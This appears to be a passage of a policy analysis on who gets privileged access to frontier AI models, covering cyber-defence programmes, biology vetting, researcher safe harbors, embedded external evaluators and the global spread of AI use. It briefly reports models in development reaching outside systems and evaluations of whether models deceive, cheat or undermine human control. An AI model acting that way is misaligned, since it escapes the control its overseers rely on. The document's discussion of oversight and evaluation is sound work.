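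The best evidence that the safeguards are strong is that Anthropic's September report includes only one case of malicious use of Fable or Mythos-class models, which involved distillation. But the report covers nine months, and Fable 5 was on sale for only about two of them. Better evidence would be the typical time between an account's first misuse and its ban, and the share of banned operators who return. The published cases include examples of both, but not enough to calculate either.

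## Who gets more than ordinary access, and how are they chosen?

A classifier that stops an attacker from looking for flaws in a program also stops the engineer who maintains it. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore loosen some safeguards for vetted security teams and scientists. Researchers who study the models themselves often want to see more of a model than any customer does, and some of their tests break the usage rules.

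### Project Glasswing

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, which it was withholding from general release, to organisations that would use it to find and repair flaws in important software. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists eleven outside launch partners: Google, Microsoft, Apple, Amazon's cloud business AWS, the chip companies Nvidia and Broadcom, the network and security companies Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Fortune (2026) reported that the partners would share what they learned with the rest of the industry.

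The model cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, two and a half times what Anthropic later charged for Fable 5. Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in credits for participants, so the price probably kept few of them out.

In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing, bringing the total to roughly 200. The new members included suppliers of power, water, health care and communications. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the main thing the organisations had in common was that a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic. The company estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. New members also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before they got the model.

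The new members came from more than 15 countries, which Anthropic did not name. Free Press Journal reported that they included India, Canada, Australia, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea. SecurityWeek noted that Anthropic did not publish a list of the new members either. Several companies announced that they had joined.

Security teams can now apply through Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program for advanced capabilities on Mythos 5.2 and on the more widely available Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Prices for Mythos 5.2 start at $8 for a million tokens of input and $40 for a million of output, less than a third of what Mythos Preview cost. By default, Anthropic keeps customers' data for 30 days to monitor for misuse.

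Some customers can also use a Mythos model without instructing it directly. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes Claude Security, a product that scans a customer's code for flaws and suggests patches. Anthropic let companies on its Enterprise plan use Mythos 5 for those scans. A scanner is harder to use to attack someone else's network than a model that takes any instruction, so Anthropic can offer it more widely.

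### One request, three answers

OpenAI launched its Trusted Access for Cyber programme as a limited pilot in February 2026, according to VPN Central's *OpenAI expands cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber access for trusted organizations*. The company then introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 tuned to refuse fewer security tasks, and expanded the programme to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams, as TestingCatalog reported. OpenAI could probably admit so many more people than Anthropic because it was relaxing the refusals of a model already on general sale.

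By May there were three levels of access. Anyone could use GPT-5.5 with its standard safeguards. Vetted cybersecurity defenders could use the same model with fewer refusals, and a smaller group responsible for critical infrastructure could preview GPT-5.5-Cyber, which refused the fewest requests.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives an example of how the access levels differed. A user asks for a working exploit, with documentation, for a published flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. The flaw lets an attacker run commands on someone else's server. With standard safeguards, either OpenAI blocks the conversation and suggests applying to the programme, or the model declines and offers something safer, such as a scanner that finds vulnerable versions. For a vetted defender, the same model writes the exploit and a deliberately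 vulnerable server to test it on.

The user then asks the model to run the exploit against a live target. GPT-5.5 declines, even for the vetted defender, and offers to help check and update the defender's own systems. GPT-5.5-Cyber builds the attack and breaks into a test service.

The same request gets different answers at different access levels mainly because OpenAI knows more about some customers than others. Differences in ability explain little, since OpenAI said that it had trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive and did not expect it to be significantly more capable. But OpenAI vets a customer once, while permission to attack a system has to come from each system's owner. A penetration tester (someone paid to break into a client's network to find its weaknesses) could use the same prompt against a client's network one day and a stranger's the next. OpenAI's rules forbid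 the second use, and the company relies on monitoring to detect it.

### The Daybreak tiers

OpenAI has since made the programme part of Daybreak, its suite of security products, and divided it into two tiers. Daybreak Blue is for work such as reviewing code, analysing malware and responding to attacks. Daybreak Red is for advanced security assessments and controlled research into vulnerabilities. The table shows what OpenAI offered at each tier in late 2026. "Reduced" means the model refuses fewer security requests, though some safeguards remain.

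| Model | Not approved | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard | Reduced | Reduced |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard | Standard, unless the user's organisation has Red | Reduced |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard | Standard | Reduced |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced, with separate approval |

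Individuals over 18 can apply for Blue, but Red is open only to approved businesses. A self-employed security researcher can therefore get reduced refusals on GPT-6 Sol but not on its successors. OpenAI said it was working to extend reduced refusals to Astra under Blue. Until it does, independent researchers will do security work with older models than large companies use.

Applicants describe their organisation, the defensive work they want to do and the account they will use. OpenAI considers their identity, the risks, the intended use and how much they could strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. A commercial contract does not guarantee approval. After approval, an administrator still has to switch Daybreak on for particular people or projects, so a company can keep the permissive setting away from staff who don't need it. The setting must also be on for each request.

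An outside developer can't use the programme to power a product for customers. OpenAI forbids resale, embedding and any use by third parties, and sends companies that want to build security products to a separate partner scheme. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* gives Cisco and Cloudflare as examples of companies the scheme is meant for. A start-up that wants to sell a competing security tool needs a place in the scheme, even if OpenAI has already approved the start-up's staff for Daybreak.

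Account security rules are strict because a vetted account is worth more to a thief. From 1 October 2026, individuals needed a paid plan, OpenAI's Advanced Account Security setting and a physical security key, a small device that proves the user's identity at sign-in. A passkey stored on a phone does not count. If the user turns off the setting or removes the key, OpenAI can withdraw approval, and the user must reapply. Organisations using GPT-6 Cyber through the API can connect only from approved internet addresses. These measures make a stolen password much less useful, but they don't stop an approved user from misusing the model.

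Applicants have little recourse. If identity verification fails, OpenAI's support staff can't override the decision or explain the checks behind it. OpenAI has also admitted to a technical error in its verification process, after which it removed the affected Blue users' access. They had to reapply, with no guarantee of getting it back.

Money is another barrier, especially for small organisations that run old systems. OpenAI has offered $1 billion in credits to defenders who can't afford Daybreak, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI puts its money where its mouth is*. OpenAI gives priority to essential services, governments, banks, nonprofits and people who maintain open-source software. The company said it intended to extend the offer to partner countries within weeks.

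### Vetting biologists

OpenAI offers GPT-Rosalind, its model for biology research, through a separate programme for life scientists. Applicants must prove their identity, affiliation and authority to apply for their organisation. OpenAI also asks for a research purpose that fits the institution's mission, and can request more documents. A university virology department could easily show such a purpose, unlike a software company that suddenly wanted help with viruses.

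Under these rules, a biologist without an institution has no obvious way to get access, although an independent security researcher can at least apply for Daybreak Blue. The difference may be justified, since nobody can recall a virus the way a company can patch its software after an attack. However, requiring an institutional affiliation gives only partial protection. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001 came from a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory, who would probably have passed this kind of check.

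Biologists and chemists using Anthropic's models at first had to use the Opus models, because Fable blocked work in professional biology and drug development. A laboratory that won credits, worth up to $50,000 per project, might be unable to spend them on the strongest model for its field. Anthropic worked with the US government to set up a programme for life scientists, and vetted researchers can now apply to use Mythos 5.2.

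### What researchers need from a model

*Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (2023), by Ben Bucknall and Robert Trager, finds that the kind of access outside researchers need depends on their research question. To test whether a model gives worse advice to people with foreign names, a researcher may need only to send it queries, as long as the provider does not replace the model during the study. Someone studying how the model produces an answer needs its internal values, and someone studying whether safety training can be undone needs to fine-tune it. Others need several models from the same family to see what changes as models get larger.

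Bucknall and Trager proposed research APIs that would provide such access while the weights stayed with the provider. Most academic programmes have offered only free or discounted use of the ordinary API, which saves researchers money but gives them no deeper access to the model.

Some providers have given selected testers more than ordinary access. OpenAI has supported outside tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4, and it chose who took part. For GPT-5, it arranged tests of deception, hacking and planning laboratory work, among other things. *External Researcher Access to Closed Foundation Models* (2024), a report commissioned by Mozilla, criticised this kind of gatekeeping. It also found that researchers who tested models without an invitation risked losing their accounts, because testing a model's safeguards can look exactly like abuse.

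The risk is real because a provider's rules may forbid the research itself, as OpenAI's ban on uninvited safety testing does. Midjourney banned the artist Reid Southen after he showed that its image generator could reproduce scenes from films, and the ban made further testing harder.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes that providers promise not to sue people who test their models in good faith and report flaws responsibly, and not to suspend their accounts. Many software companies already promise not to sue security researchers. That promise would do little alone, since a provider can also end a study by closing the researcher's account.

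An attacker can claim to be a researcher. If a provider is barred from suspending anyone who makes that claim, it loses one of its few quick responses to misuse. But if the provider decides who is acting in good faith, it can still suspend its critics. Longpre and colleagues therefore suggested that universities or other trusted organisations approve researchers in advance, and that independent reviewers hear appeals against suspensions.

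### Assessors inside the companies

Until recently, outside testers usually saw a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late. A company's own staff may use a model for months before the public does, and in 2026 some models still in development reached outside systems. Testing the finished model could not have caught those incidents. Some risks also depend on how a company monitors and responds to its models, which a tester can't discover by sending queries.

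In September 2026, Anthropic promised to let outside assessors work inside the company with access like an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon promised the same. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, the nonprofit that also tested GPT-5.6 Sol, had started. The team has six people, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), and Anthropic supplies their office space and equipment. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture.

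OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in November and named four assessors, each with a particular subject: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares three of these arrangements across the two companies.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of pilot | No end date announced | Four months | Six weeks |
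| Subject | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Whether models try to undermine human control | Whether OpenAI's tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating |
| What the company can have removed | Information in narrow, agreed categories | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Other limits on publishing | None announced | Staff conversations, unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently | All results on models used only inside OpenAI |
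| What assessors can say about the limits | Whether they think a redaction was justified | How redactions affect their conclusions | Whether the restrictions made a meaningful difference |

Anthropic's categories include customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture, according to Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. The company has given up any right to block publication.

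The new access has let METR disagree publicly with Anthropic on a question that matters for Anthropic's safety policy. In one of its first reports under that access, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

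Readers could not judge the evidence for themselves, however. Anthropic's right to redact any non-public information from METR's accompanying *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was wider than the narrow categories suggest. Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" on the grounds that the details could help other companies speed up their AI development. METR was able to list the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing but have to trust METR's judgment of it.

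Gyges (2026) questions METR's independence in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, citing METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. The ties don't show that METR softened anything, and its disagreement over the threshold is some evidence that it didn't. They matter more when the evidence is redacted, because readers then have to rely on METR's reputation.

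OpenAI's terms are tighter. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on each request for more access, though Transluce can publish what it requested and whether OpenAI granted it. Transluce takes no payment. It can't publish results about internal models, which is a serious limit because outsiders can't test those models themselves. The unredacted report goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can act on findings that the public never sees.

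The assessors also cannot talk freely with staff. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved as a contact approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. Under this rule, an employee with a complaint about management might well say nothing. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, also objected that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for this work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

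Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that the terms fall short of Altman's promise. Mowshowitz also thought Goodfire's role looked like contract work, since its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. That work may still make the models safer, but unlike METR's report on Anthropic, it is not an independent check on the company.

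### Friends, incumbents and compatriots

Selective access gives providers power in other companies' markets. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview. A security company with the model could win customers by finding flaws that its competitors missed. Selective access also lets the provider sell a capability that it considers too dangerous to offer to everyone.

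The list of Glasswing's first members gives some support to the complaint of favoritism. All eleven outside launch partners are based in the United States. Two of them, Amazon and Google, had invested in Anthropic, and two more, Microsoft and Nvidia, had agreed to do so in November 2025. But the partners also make the operating systems, browsers, chips and cloud services that much of the world relies on, so someone with no ties to Anthropic who chose by the number of people at risk would have picked most of them too. The list alone can't show whether favoritism played a part.

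The choice of criterion matters more than suspected favouritism. A provider that selects organisations by how many people an attack would affect will favour large ones. Even if it applies this rule honestly, it can leave out a hospital in a small country or a three-person company with a better way to find flaws. Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need the most advanced tools, but its 200 or so members in June were at most one in a thousand of them.

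Anthropic replies that the realistic alternative in April was to share the model with nobody. It did not yet have safeguards strong enough for general release, and it expected other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, perhaps without any safeguards. In the meantime, its first 50 or so partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws. When the Linux Foundation's developers fix a flaw in shared software, everyone who installs the update is safer, including people in countries where Anthropic admitted no one.

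This is a good argument for vetting, but it justifies some uses better than others. Other people benefit when a member repairs software they use, but much less when a bank repairs its private systems or a security company improves a product it sells. The argument also weakens with time. Once a provider has had months to write down its criteria and take applications, the emergency no longer explains why it keeps its list unpublished or rejects applicants without giving reasons. Anthropic's move from choosing partners to taking applications is an improvement in this respect, and so is OpenAI's tier for individuals.

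The case for letting a company choose its own assessors is even weaker. A defender who gets Mythos through a personal connection may still fix the software, but an assessor chosen for being agreeable could make a company look safer than it is, and outsiders would find this hard to detect. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI described what it wanted from assessors, including time to fix problems before publication. Such a delay is normal when someone finds a security flaw, but it is harder to defend when an assessor finds that a company has broken a promise.

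### Could somebody else choose?

Shevlane suggests that independent bodies could set the rules for access, and the EU already has a similar arrangement for online platforms. Under its Digital Services Act, researchers can apply to a national regulator for non-public data from the largest platforms. The regulator checks that they belong to a research organisation, are independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and can keep the data secure. If it approves them, the platform normally has to provide the data. The law covers risks that platforms create and does not give researchers a general right to examine language models.

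Longpre and colleagues' proposal would work in a similar way without a new law. A university would risk its reputation on the researchers it vouched for, and the provider would not have to investigate each one. Researchers without a university would need someone else to vouch for them, so the scheme would have to include other organisations to avoid replacing one exclusive group with another.

Such a body would have trouble handling access to the most dangerous capabilities. It would need to understand a new model almost as soon as the provider did, and it would bear less of the blame than the provider if an approved user caused a disaster. It would also take time to set up. If Anthropic had waited six months for one before starting Glasswing, defenders could have lost most or all of their expected head start. Governments can act faster and know more about threats. SecurityWeek reported that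 Anthropic was expanding Mythos access alongside US government partners. But a foreign applicant has little reason to regard the US government as neutral.

Dividing the work seems more practical. An outside body could publish criteria, check applicants and hear appeals, while the provider could still suspend an account in an emergency but would have to explain the decision afterwards. The AI Evaluator Forum has already made a modest start for assessors by publishing a standard for the minimum conditions under which evaluators should work, and Transluce will use it to report the conditions at OpenAI. The standard will let readers compare assessors' access, but OpenAI still decides whom to invite.

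## Why spread access beyond the country where a model is built, and does it work?

Many of the leading language models come from the United States, and most of the people who might use them live elsewhere. Governments, companies and campaigners say they want access to spread, but for different reasons, and a policy that serves one of them may do little for another. For example, a company that wants sales will start where customers have money, while a programme meant to help poor countries catch up has to start in those countries.

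### Five different aims

In February 2026, India hosted the AI Impact Summit, the latest in a series of international meetings on AI. The series began at Bletchley Park in 2023 with the existential risks of advanced AI, and had turned to AI's practical effects by the New Delhi summit, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). The summit's declaration, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), states the broadest aim of spreading access: to share the economic and social gains. It describes affordable internet connections as a precondition and calls for cheaper access to AI resources. Ninety countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund endorsed it. The countries included the United States and China, as well as Cuba, Iran and Russia, where OpenAI would not serve developers when it opened GPT-3 to the public in 2021.

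Serving more languages is a narrower aim than spreading access to more countries. A model that handles no Indian language can still help an Indian software company whose staff work in English, but a farmer who speaks only Bhojpuri can't use it.

Another reason is that people in other countries notice faults that a provider's own staff would miss. In *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026) give the example of a test of a model's health answers, translated from English into an Indian language. Tuberculosis is common in India and much rarer in parts of the West, so the translated test may contain none of the questions Indian patients would ask about it. Bhatia and colleagues want local specialists to design and run such tests independently of the companies. Like other outside researchers, these testers would need the provider's permission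 to probe the model.

The US government openly wants to win markets. The U.S. Department of Commerce said, when inviting companies to join its export programme, that the programme would support well-paid American jobs and help ensure that the world's AI infrastructure is "built on American technology, standards, and values". The second aim goes beyond sales, because a country that builds its public services on American chips, models and technical standards will find it expensive to switch, which gives the United States influence there for years. Officials describe this as leadership, though critics could fairly say that it binds other states to American technology.

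OpenAI (2025) combined most of these aims when it announced OpenAI for Countries, its partnership programme with governments. It promised better health care and education, services in local languages and new companies. It also said that partner countries would invest in "continued US-led AI leadership" and presented the programme as an alternative to authoritarian AI. OpenAI's Chris Lehane similarly said in Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* (2025) that the world would have to choose between democratic and autocratic AI. The offer therefore combines public services with support for US leadership in AI, even though a partner government may want the services and care little about US leadership.

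### How companies and governments extend access

The simplest way to spread access is for a provider to add a country to its list of supported regions, so that developers there can open accounts. This probably costs the provider little beyond legal and payment work. Anthropic's usage data covered more than 150 countries in 2025. The other methods cost more, and most involve governments.

Under OpenAI for Countries, OpenAI offers to help a partner country build data centres, adapt ChatGPT to the local language and culture, and set up a start-up fund with both local money and OpenAI's own. It planned ten projects for the first phase. In 2026, it added work on education, health, skills, disaster response and cybersecurity, and Singapore joined the education part in May (OpenAI, 2026). Microsoft estimates that about 61% of working-age people in Singapore were already using AI in late 2025, the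 second-highest share in the world. The partnership may therefore deepen use in Singapore, but it can do little for countries where few people use AI.

President Trump ordered the American AI Exports Program in July 2025, partly to reduce other countries' dependence on AI from America's adversaries, as the law firm Baker Botts explains. Groups of companies then proposed packages that covered every layer of the technology, from chips and data to models, security and applications. They submitted 78 proposals by the deadline, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). In November 2026, the Commerce Department chose 33 of them. By then it had renamed the program the American SI Exports Program, since the administration now calls AI "Super Intelligence".

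American commercial diplomats will offer foreign buyers a menu of these packages. Stan's *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (2026) reports that a chosen package gets diplomatic support, faster reviews of export licences and priority referrals for federal financing. IANS's *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (2026) notes that selection is not an export contract, and that just 19 companies, including Microsoft and IBM, lead all 33 groups. Since 30 November, companies can also apply for help with a single deal, supplying only the layers that the deal needs.

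*It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) urged the administration to use the programme as a tool of foreign policy rather than approve deals that industry would pursue anyway. It is too early to tell which the administration is doing, since the first packages won their status only in November. Even if the programme works, its natural customer is a ministry or a large company with a budget for data centres. A developer in Nairobi who wants to spend $20 a month on an API gains little from it directly.

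Local hosting means running a model on computers in the country where people use it. Sensitive records can then stay under local law, which makes it easier for a government to let a model process them. Local hosting requires advanced chips, most of which need U.S. approval to be exported. The United States has agreed to let Qatar buy tens of billions of dollars' worth of these chips, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026).

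Advanced chips have become harder for other countries to get. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, a November 2026 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, requires exporters to have a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because the bureau sees a higher risk that somebody will divert them elsewhere. Chips for companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the companies meet reporting rules. An American company that meets those rules could therefore equip a data centre in São Paulo without a licence, while chips for a Brazilian company's data centre in the same city would need one. Both data centres would count as local hosting, although only the Brazilian company's would be under local control.

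Providers also give developers free API credits. Solaiman and colleagues note that these help researchers with little money, but that malicious users can claim them too. Credits suit a trial or a study with an end date, but a product that depends on them needs other funding when they run out.

At the New Delhi summit, companies also agreed to publish anonymised findings about how people use AI, and to work with governments and local groups on testing models in under-represented languages, according to IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* (2026). The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and the Indian company Sarvam among those that joined.

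Both commitments are voluntary. Neither obliges a company to enter a new country, lower a price or meet a given standard in any language. Each company can also choose its own tests, which will make the results hard to compare. The governments promised no more than the companies did. Their declaration only "takes note" of a non-binding charter on spreading access to AI, and White House official Michael Kratsios said at the summit that the United States would "totally reject global governance of AI", TIME reported.

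The language commitment could still be useful, because the existing tests are poor. Bhatia and colleagues cite a Microsoft Research survey that found many languages with millions of speakers appear in only one benchmark. They also describe a better method, used for a set of health tests called Samiksha. Microsoft and the Collective Intelligence Project built these tests with Indian community health workers, who knew which words patients use and how long they want answers to be.

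### BLOOM and helping to build the model

All these schemes deliver a finished model to people who had no part in making it. BigScience, an open research collaboration hosted by Hugging Face, instead involved researchers from dozens of countries in building one. More than 1,000 took part in 2021 and 2022, most of them as volunteers, and the French state provided time on a public supercomputer. They produced BLOOM, a freely downloadable model with 176 billion parameters, released in July 2022.

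The participants in the BLOOM project chose the languages, gathered the text and debated the licence, which a company's customers don't get to do. The training text covered 46 human languages, including about 20 from sub-Saharan Africa and 13 from South Asia. But the African languages together made up well under 1% of the text. Little digital writing exists in these languages, and volunteers can't quickly make up for the shortage.

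The open project was better documented than company projects usually are. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023) scored ten organisations on what they disclosed about their main model. For Hugging Face, this was BLOOMZ, a version of BLOOM tuned to follow instructions. BLOOMZ scored 86% for disclosures about the labour behind the data, against an average of 17%, and 100% for disclosures about its training methods. Despite the wide participation in the project, it scored zero for disclosures about risks and measures to reduce them.

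It is harder to establish how much people used BLOOM. Its clearest use was in research, where others could inspect it and build on it, as the BLOOMZ researchers did. Bommasani and colleagues found that none of the ten organisations disclosed which countries their model affected, and a downloaded copy sends no usage data back, so nobody knows how many Yoruba or Wolof speakers ever used it. Few of the volunteers' universities would have had enough spare hardware to run the full model. The collaboration had no sales to pay for a successor, so BLOOM became outdated while companies kept replacing their models.

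### Who uses language models now?

Microsoft (2026) provides the broadest estimates of the share of working-age people who have used any generative AI product. It bases them on anonymised data from its own products, adjusted for differences in devices and internet access, and compares the Global North, roughly the richer countries, with the Global South. The figures for early 2026 come from a later report by Microsoft (2026), and those for the second quarter come from IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), a Chinese news report on the September edition.

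| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap in percentage points | North divided by South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

Microsoft describes the divide as widening, which is true in percentage points, but the ratio has barely changed because use has grown by about a quarter in both groups. Poorer countries started from a lower level and their use is growing almost as fast proportionally, so these figures show no sign that they are catching up.

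Living in the country that builds the models does not make people use them. In the second quarter of 2026, the United States ranked 21st in AI use, at 33.0% of working-age people. The share was more than 70% in the United Arab Emirates and 64.3% in Singapore. Thailand's was 13.4%, according to the Thai news agency InfoQuest (2026). Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) warns that the estimates are weaker for Russia, Iran and parts of China, where coverage is limited. The estimates also count someone who tried a chatbot once the same as someone who uses it all day.

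In January 2026, Anthropic (2026) listed the United States, India, Japan, Britain and South Korea as the countries with the most total use of its own model, Claude. India ranks high in large part because of its population. In a September 2025 report, Anthropic divided each country's share of Claude use by its share of working-age people, so a score of 1 means average use. Singapore scored 4.6 and Canada 2.9, while Indonesia scored 0.36, India 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2. Use per working-age person was therefore about 17 times as high in Singapore as in India.

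Income explains much of this. Anthropic found that a country with 1% higher GDP per person tends to have 0.7% higher Claude use per person. If that held across the whole range, a country ten times as rich would use Claude about five times as much per person (10<sup>0.7</sup> ≈ 5). Richer countries also have better internet connections and more office work, so we can't use this figure to predict what would happen if incomes alone rose.

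Strauss (2026) reanalysed Anthropic's data in *Does GDP per Capita Really Predict AI Adoption?* and found that the link between GDP per capita and AI adoption does not hold among middle-income countries, where much of the world's population lives. If Strauss is right, that is fairly good news for anyone trying to widen access, because it suggests that something easier to change than national income may matter in those countries.

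ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users by May 2026, and OpenAI is now more concerned with how deeply people use it than with how many do. OpenAI calls the gap between what its models can do and what people do with them a "capability overhang", and offers OpenAI for Countries as a way to close it. The gap is real, but OpenAI sells AI and so has an interest in describing light use as a problem.

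These data are still an improvement on 2023, when no major provider reported where people used its model. But they mostly describe people who use chat products. An outside developer in Lagos might serve 50,000 people through one API account, and the published figures include little information about how many such developers each country has.

### The barriers after a country is on the list

Nearly four billion people lack the electricity, internet connection or computing that AI requires, according to Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report*, so they can't use a model even if its provider allows it. Access policies can't fix that, but providers can do more about price and language. The two are connected because API customers pay by the token, and the same text takes more tokens in some languages than in others.

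A model divides text into tokens using a fixed list of common fragments. The list reflects the text its makers had, much of it English, so a common English word is often a single token, while a word in a less common language may break into several. Customers using that language then pay more for the same meaning, wait longer for answers, and can fit less text within the model's limit.

Suppose a developer builds a study helper on Fable 5 at its launch price of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. In English, each exchange uses 600 tokens for the instructions and question and 200 for the answer, which costs $0.006 plus $0.01, or 1.6 cents. A pupil who asks ten questions a day costs the developer $4.80 a month. Suppose also that the same text takes twice as many tokens in Chichewa, the most widely spoken language in Malawi, though the true ratio depends on the model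 and the text. The table compares the cost with monthly economic output per person, which is roughly $7,000 in the United States and $50 in Malawi.

| | English, United States | English, Malawi | Chichewa, Malawi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per exchange | 600 in, 200 out | 600 in, 200 out | 1,200 in, 400 out |
| Cost per exchange | 1.6 cents | 1.6 cents | 3.2 cents |
| Cost of 300 exchanges a month | $4.80 | $4.80 | $9.60 |
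| Share of monthly output per person | 0.07% | 9.6% | 19% |

The language penalty doubles the bill, but the difference in income matters far more. Even if the tokenizer split Chichewa as efficiently as English, the Malawian pupil's use would still cost almost a tenth of output per person. If the instructions make up 500 of the 600 input tokens, keeping them in English cuts the monthly cost from $9.60 to $8.10. Choosing a model at a tenth of the price saves much more and brings the cost of the Chichewa version down to about 2% of output per person.

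This supports the argument in the World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* that developing economies have most to gain from "small AI", meaning cheap models adapted to particular tasks and local languages. It also means that the strongest models will mostly reach poor countries through uses where one answer serves many people, such as a radio lesson or a diagnosis guide for a whole clinic.

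Developers who can afford API access may still be unable to get it, because an account generally requires a card that works internationally, and some models also require an identity document from a supported country. Developers who earn in local currency and pay in dollars also take on exchange-rate risk. If Malawi's kwacha loses a fifth of its dollar value, the same bill costs 25% more in kwacha, while the developer's customers have no more money to spend.

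A model may also be worse in the user's language. Microsoft found lower use in countries such as Malawi and Laos, where most people speak languages with little digital text, even after adjusting for income and internet access. In its report on early 2026, Microsoft attributed part of the rapid growth in Asia to models getting better at Asian languages, with Japan as the main example. The two findings are consistent, but Microsoft sells AI in Japan, and other things changed there at the same time. If language ability does drive use, training better multilingual models may widen access more than any partnership between governments.

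Better language coverage makes safety harder to maintain. In the 2025 talk *Access Considerations for Generative AI Systems Beyond Release*, Solaiman pointed out that when a model is opened to speakers of a less common language, meaningful monitoring in that language is hard to provide, and that social media companies' failures to provide it had devastating consequences. A provider with few Chichewa speakers on its staff will struggle to check whether its classifiers catch a scam written in Chichewa or wrongly block harmless homework. Local testers of the kind Bhatia and colleagues describe could help with both.

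### Dependence or no access?

A country that overcomes these barriers and puts a foreign model into its schools, tax office and hospitals then relies on a company it can't regulate and on that company's government. The provider can raise the price or retire the model, and the US government can also intervene, as it did in June 2026, when foreign users suddenly lost access to Fable 5. Local hosting protects the country's data but does not remove this risk if the provider still controls the model and the United States still licenses the chips. A local company that might have built something better suited to the country may also lose its potential customers before it starts.

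The usual reply is that the alternative may be no access. Very few countries can afford to train a leading model, and if a national one takes ten years, today's pupils will have left school before it is ready. A developer who builds a good product on a foreign model also gains skills, customers and data that remain useful after switching suppliers.

This reply is convincing for a study app, whose maker can switch to another model in a week or two while users manage without it, but weaker for a tax office. It also assumes that the country has only one offer. In practice, governments can use competing offers from American and Chinese suppliers to bargain, and some can run open-weight models themselves. The US government has an export programme partly because it thinks relying on a rival's AI is dangerous, so it can hardly dismiss another government's same worry about American AI.

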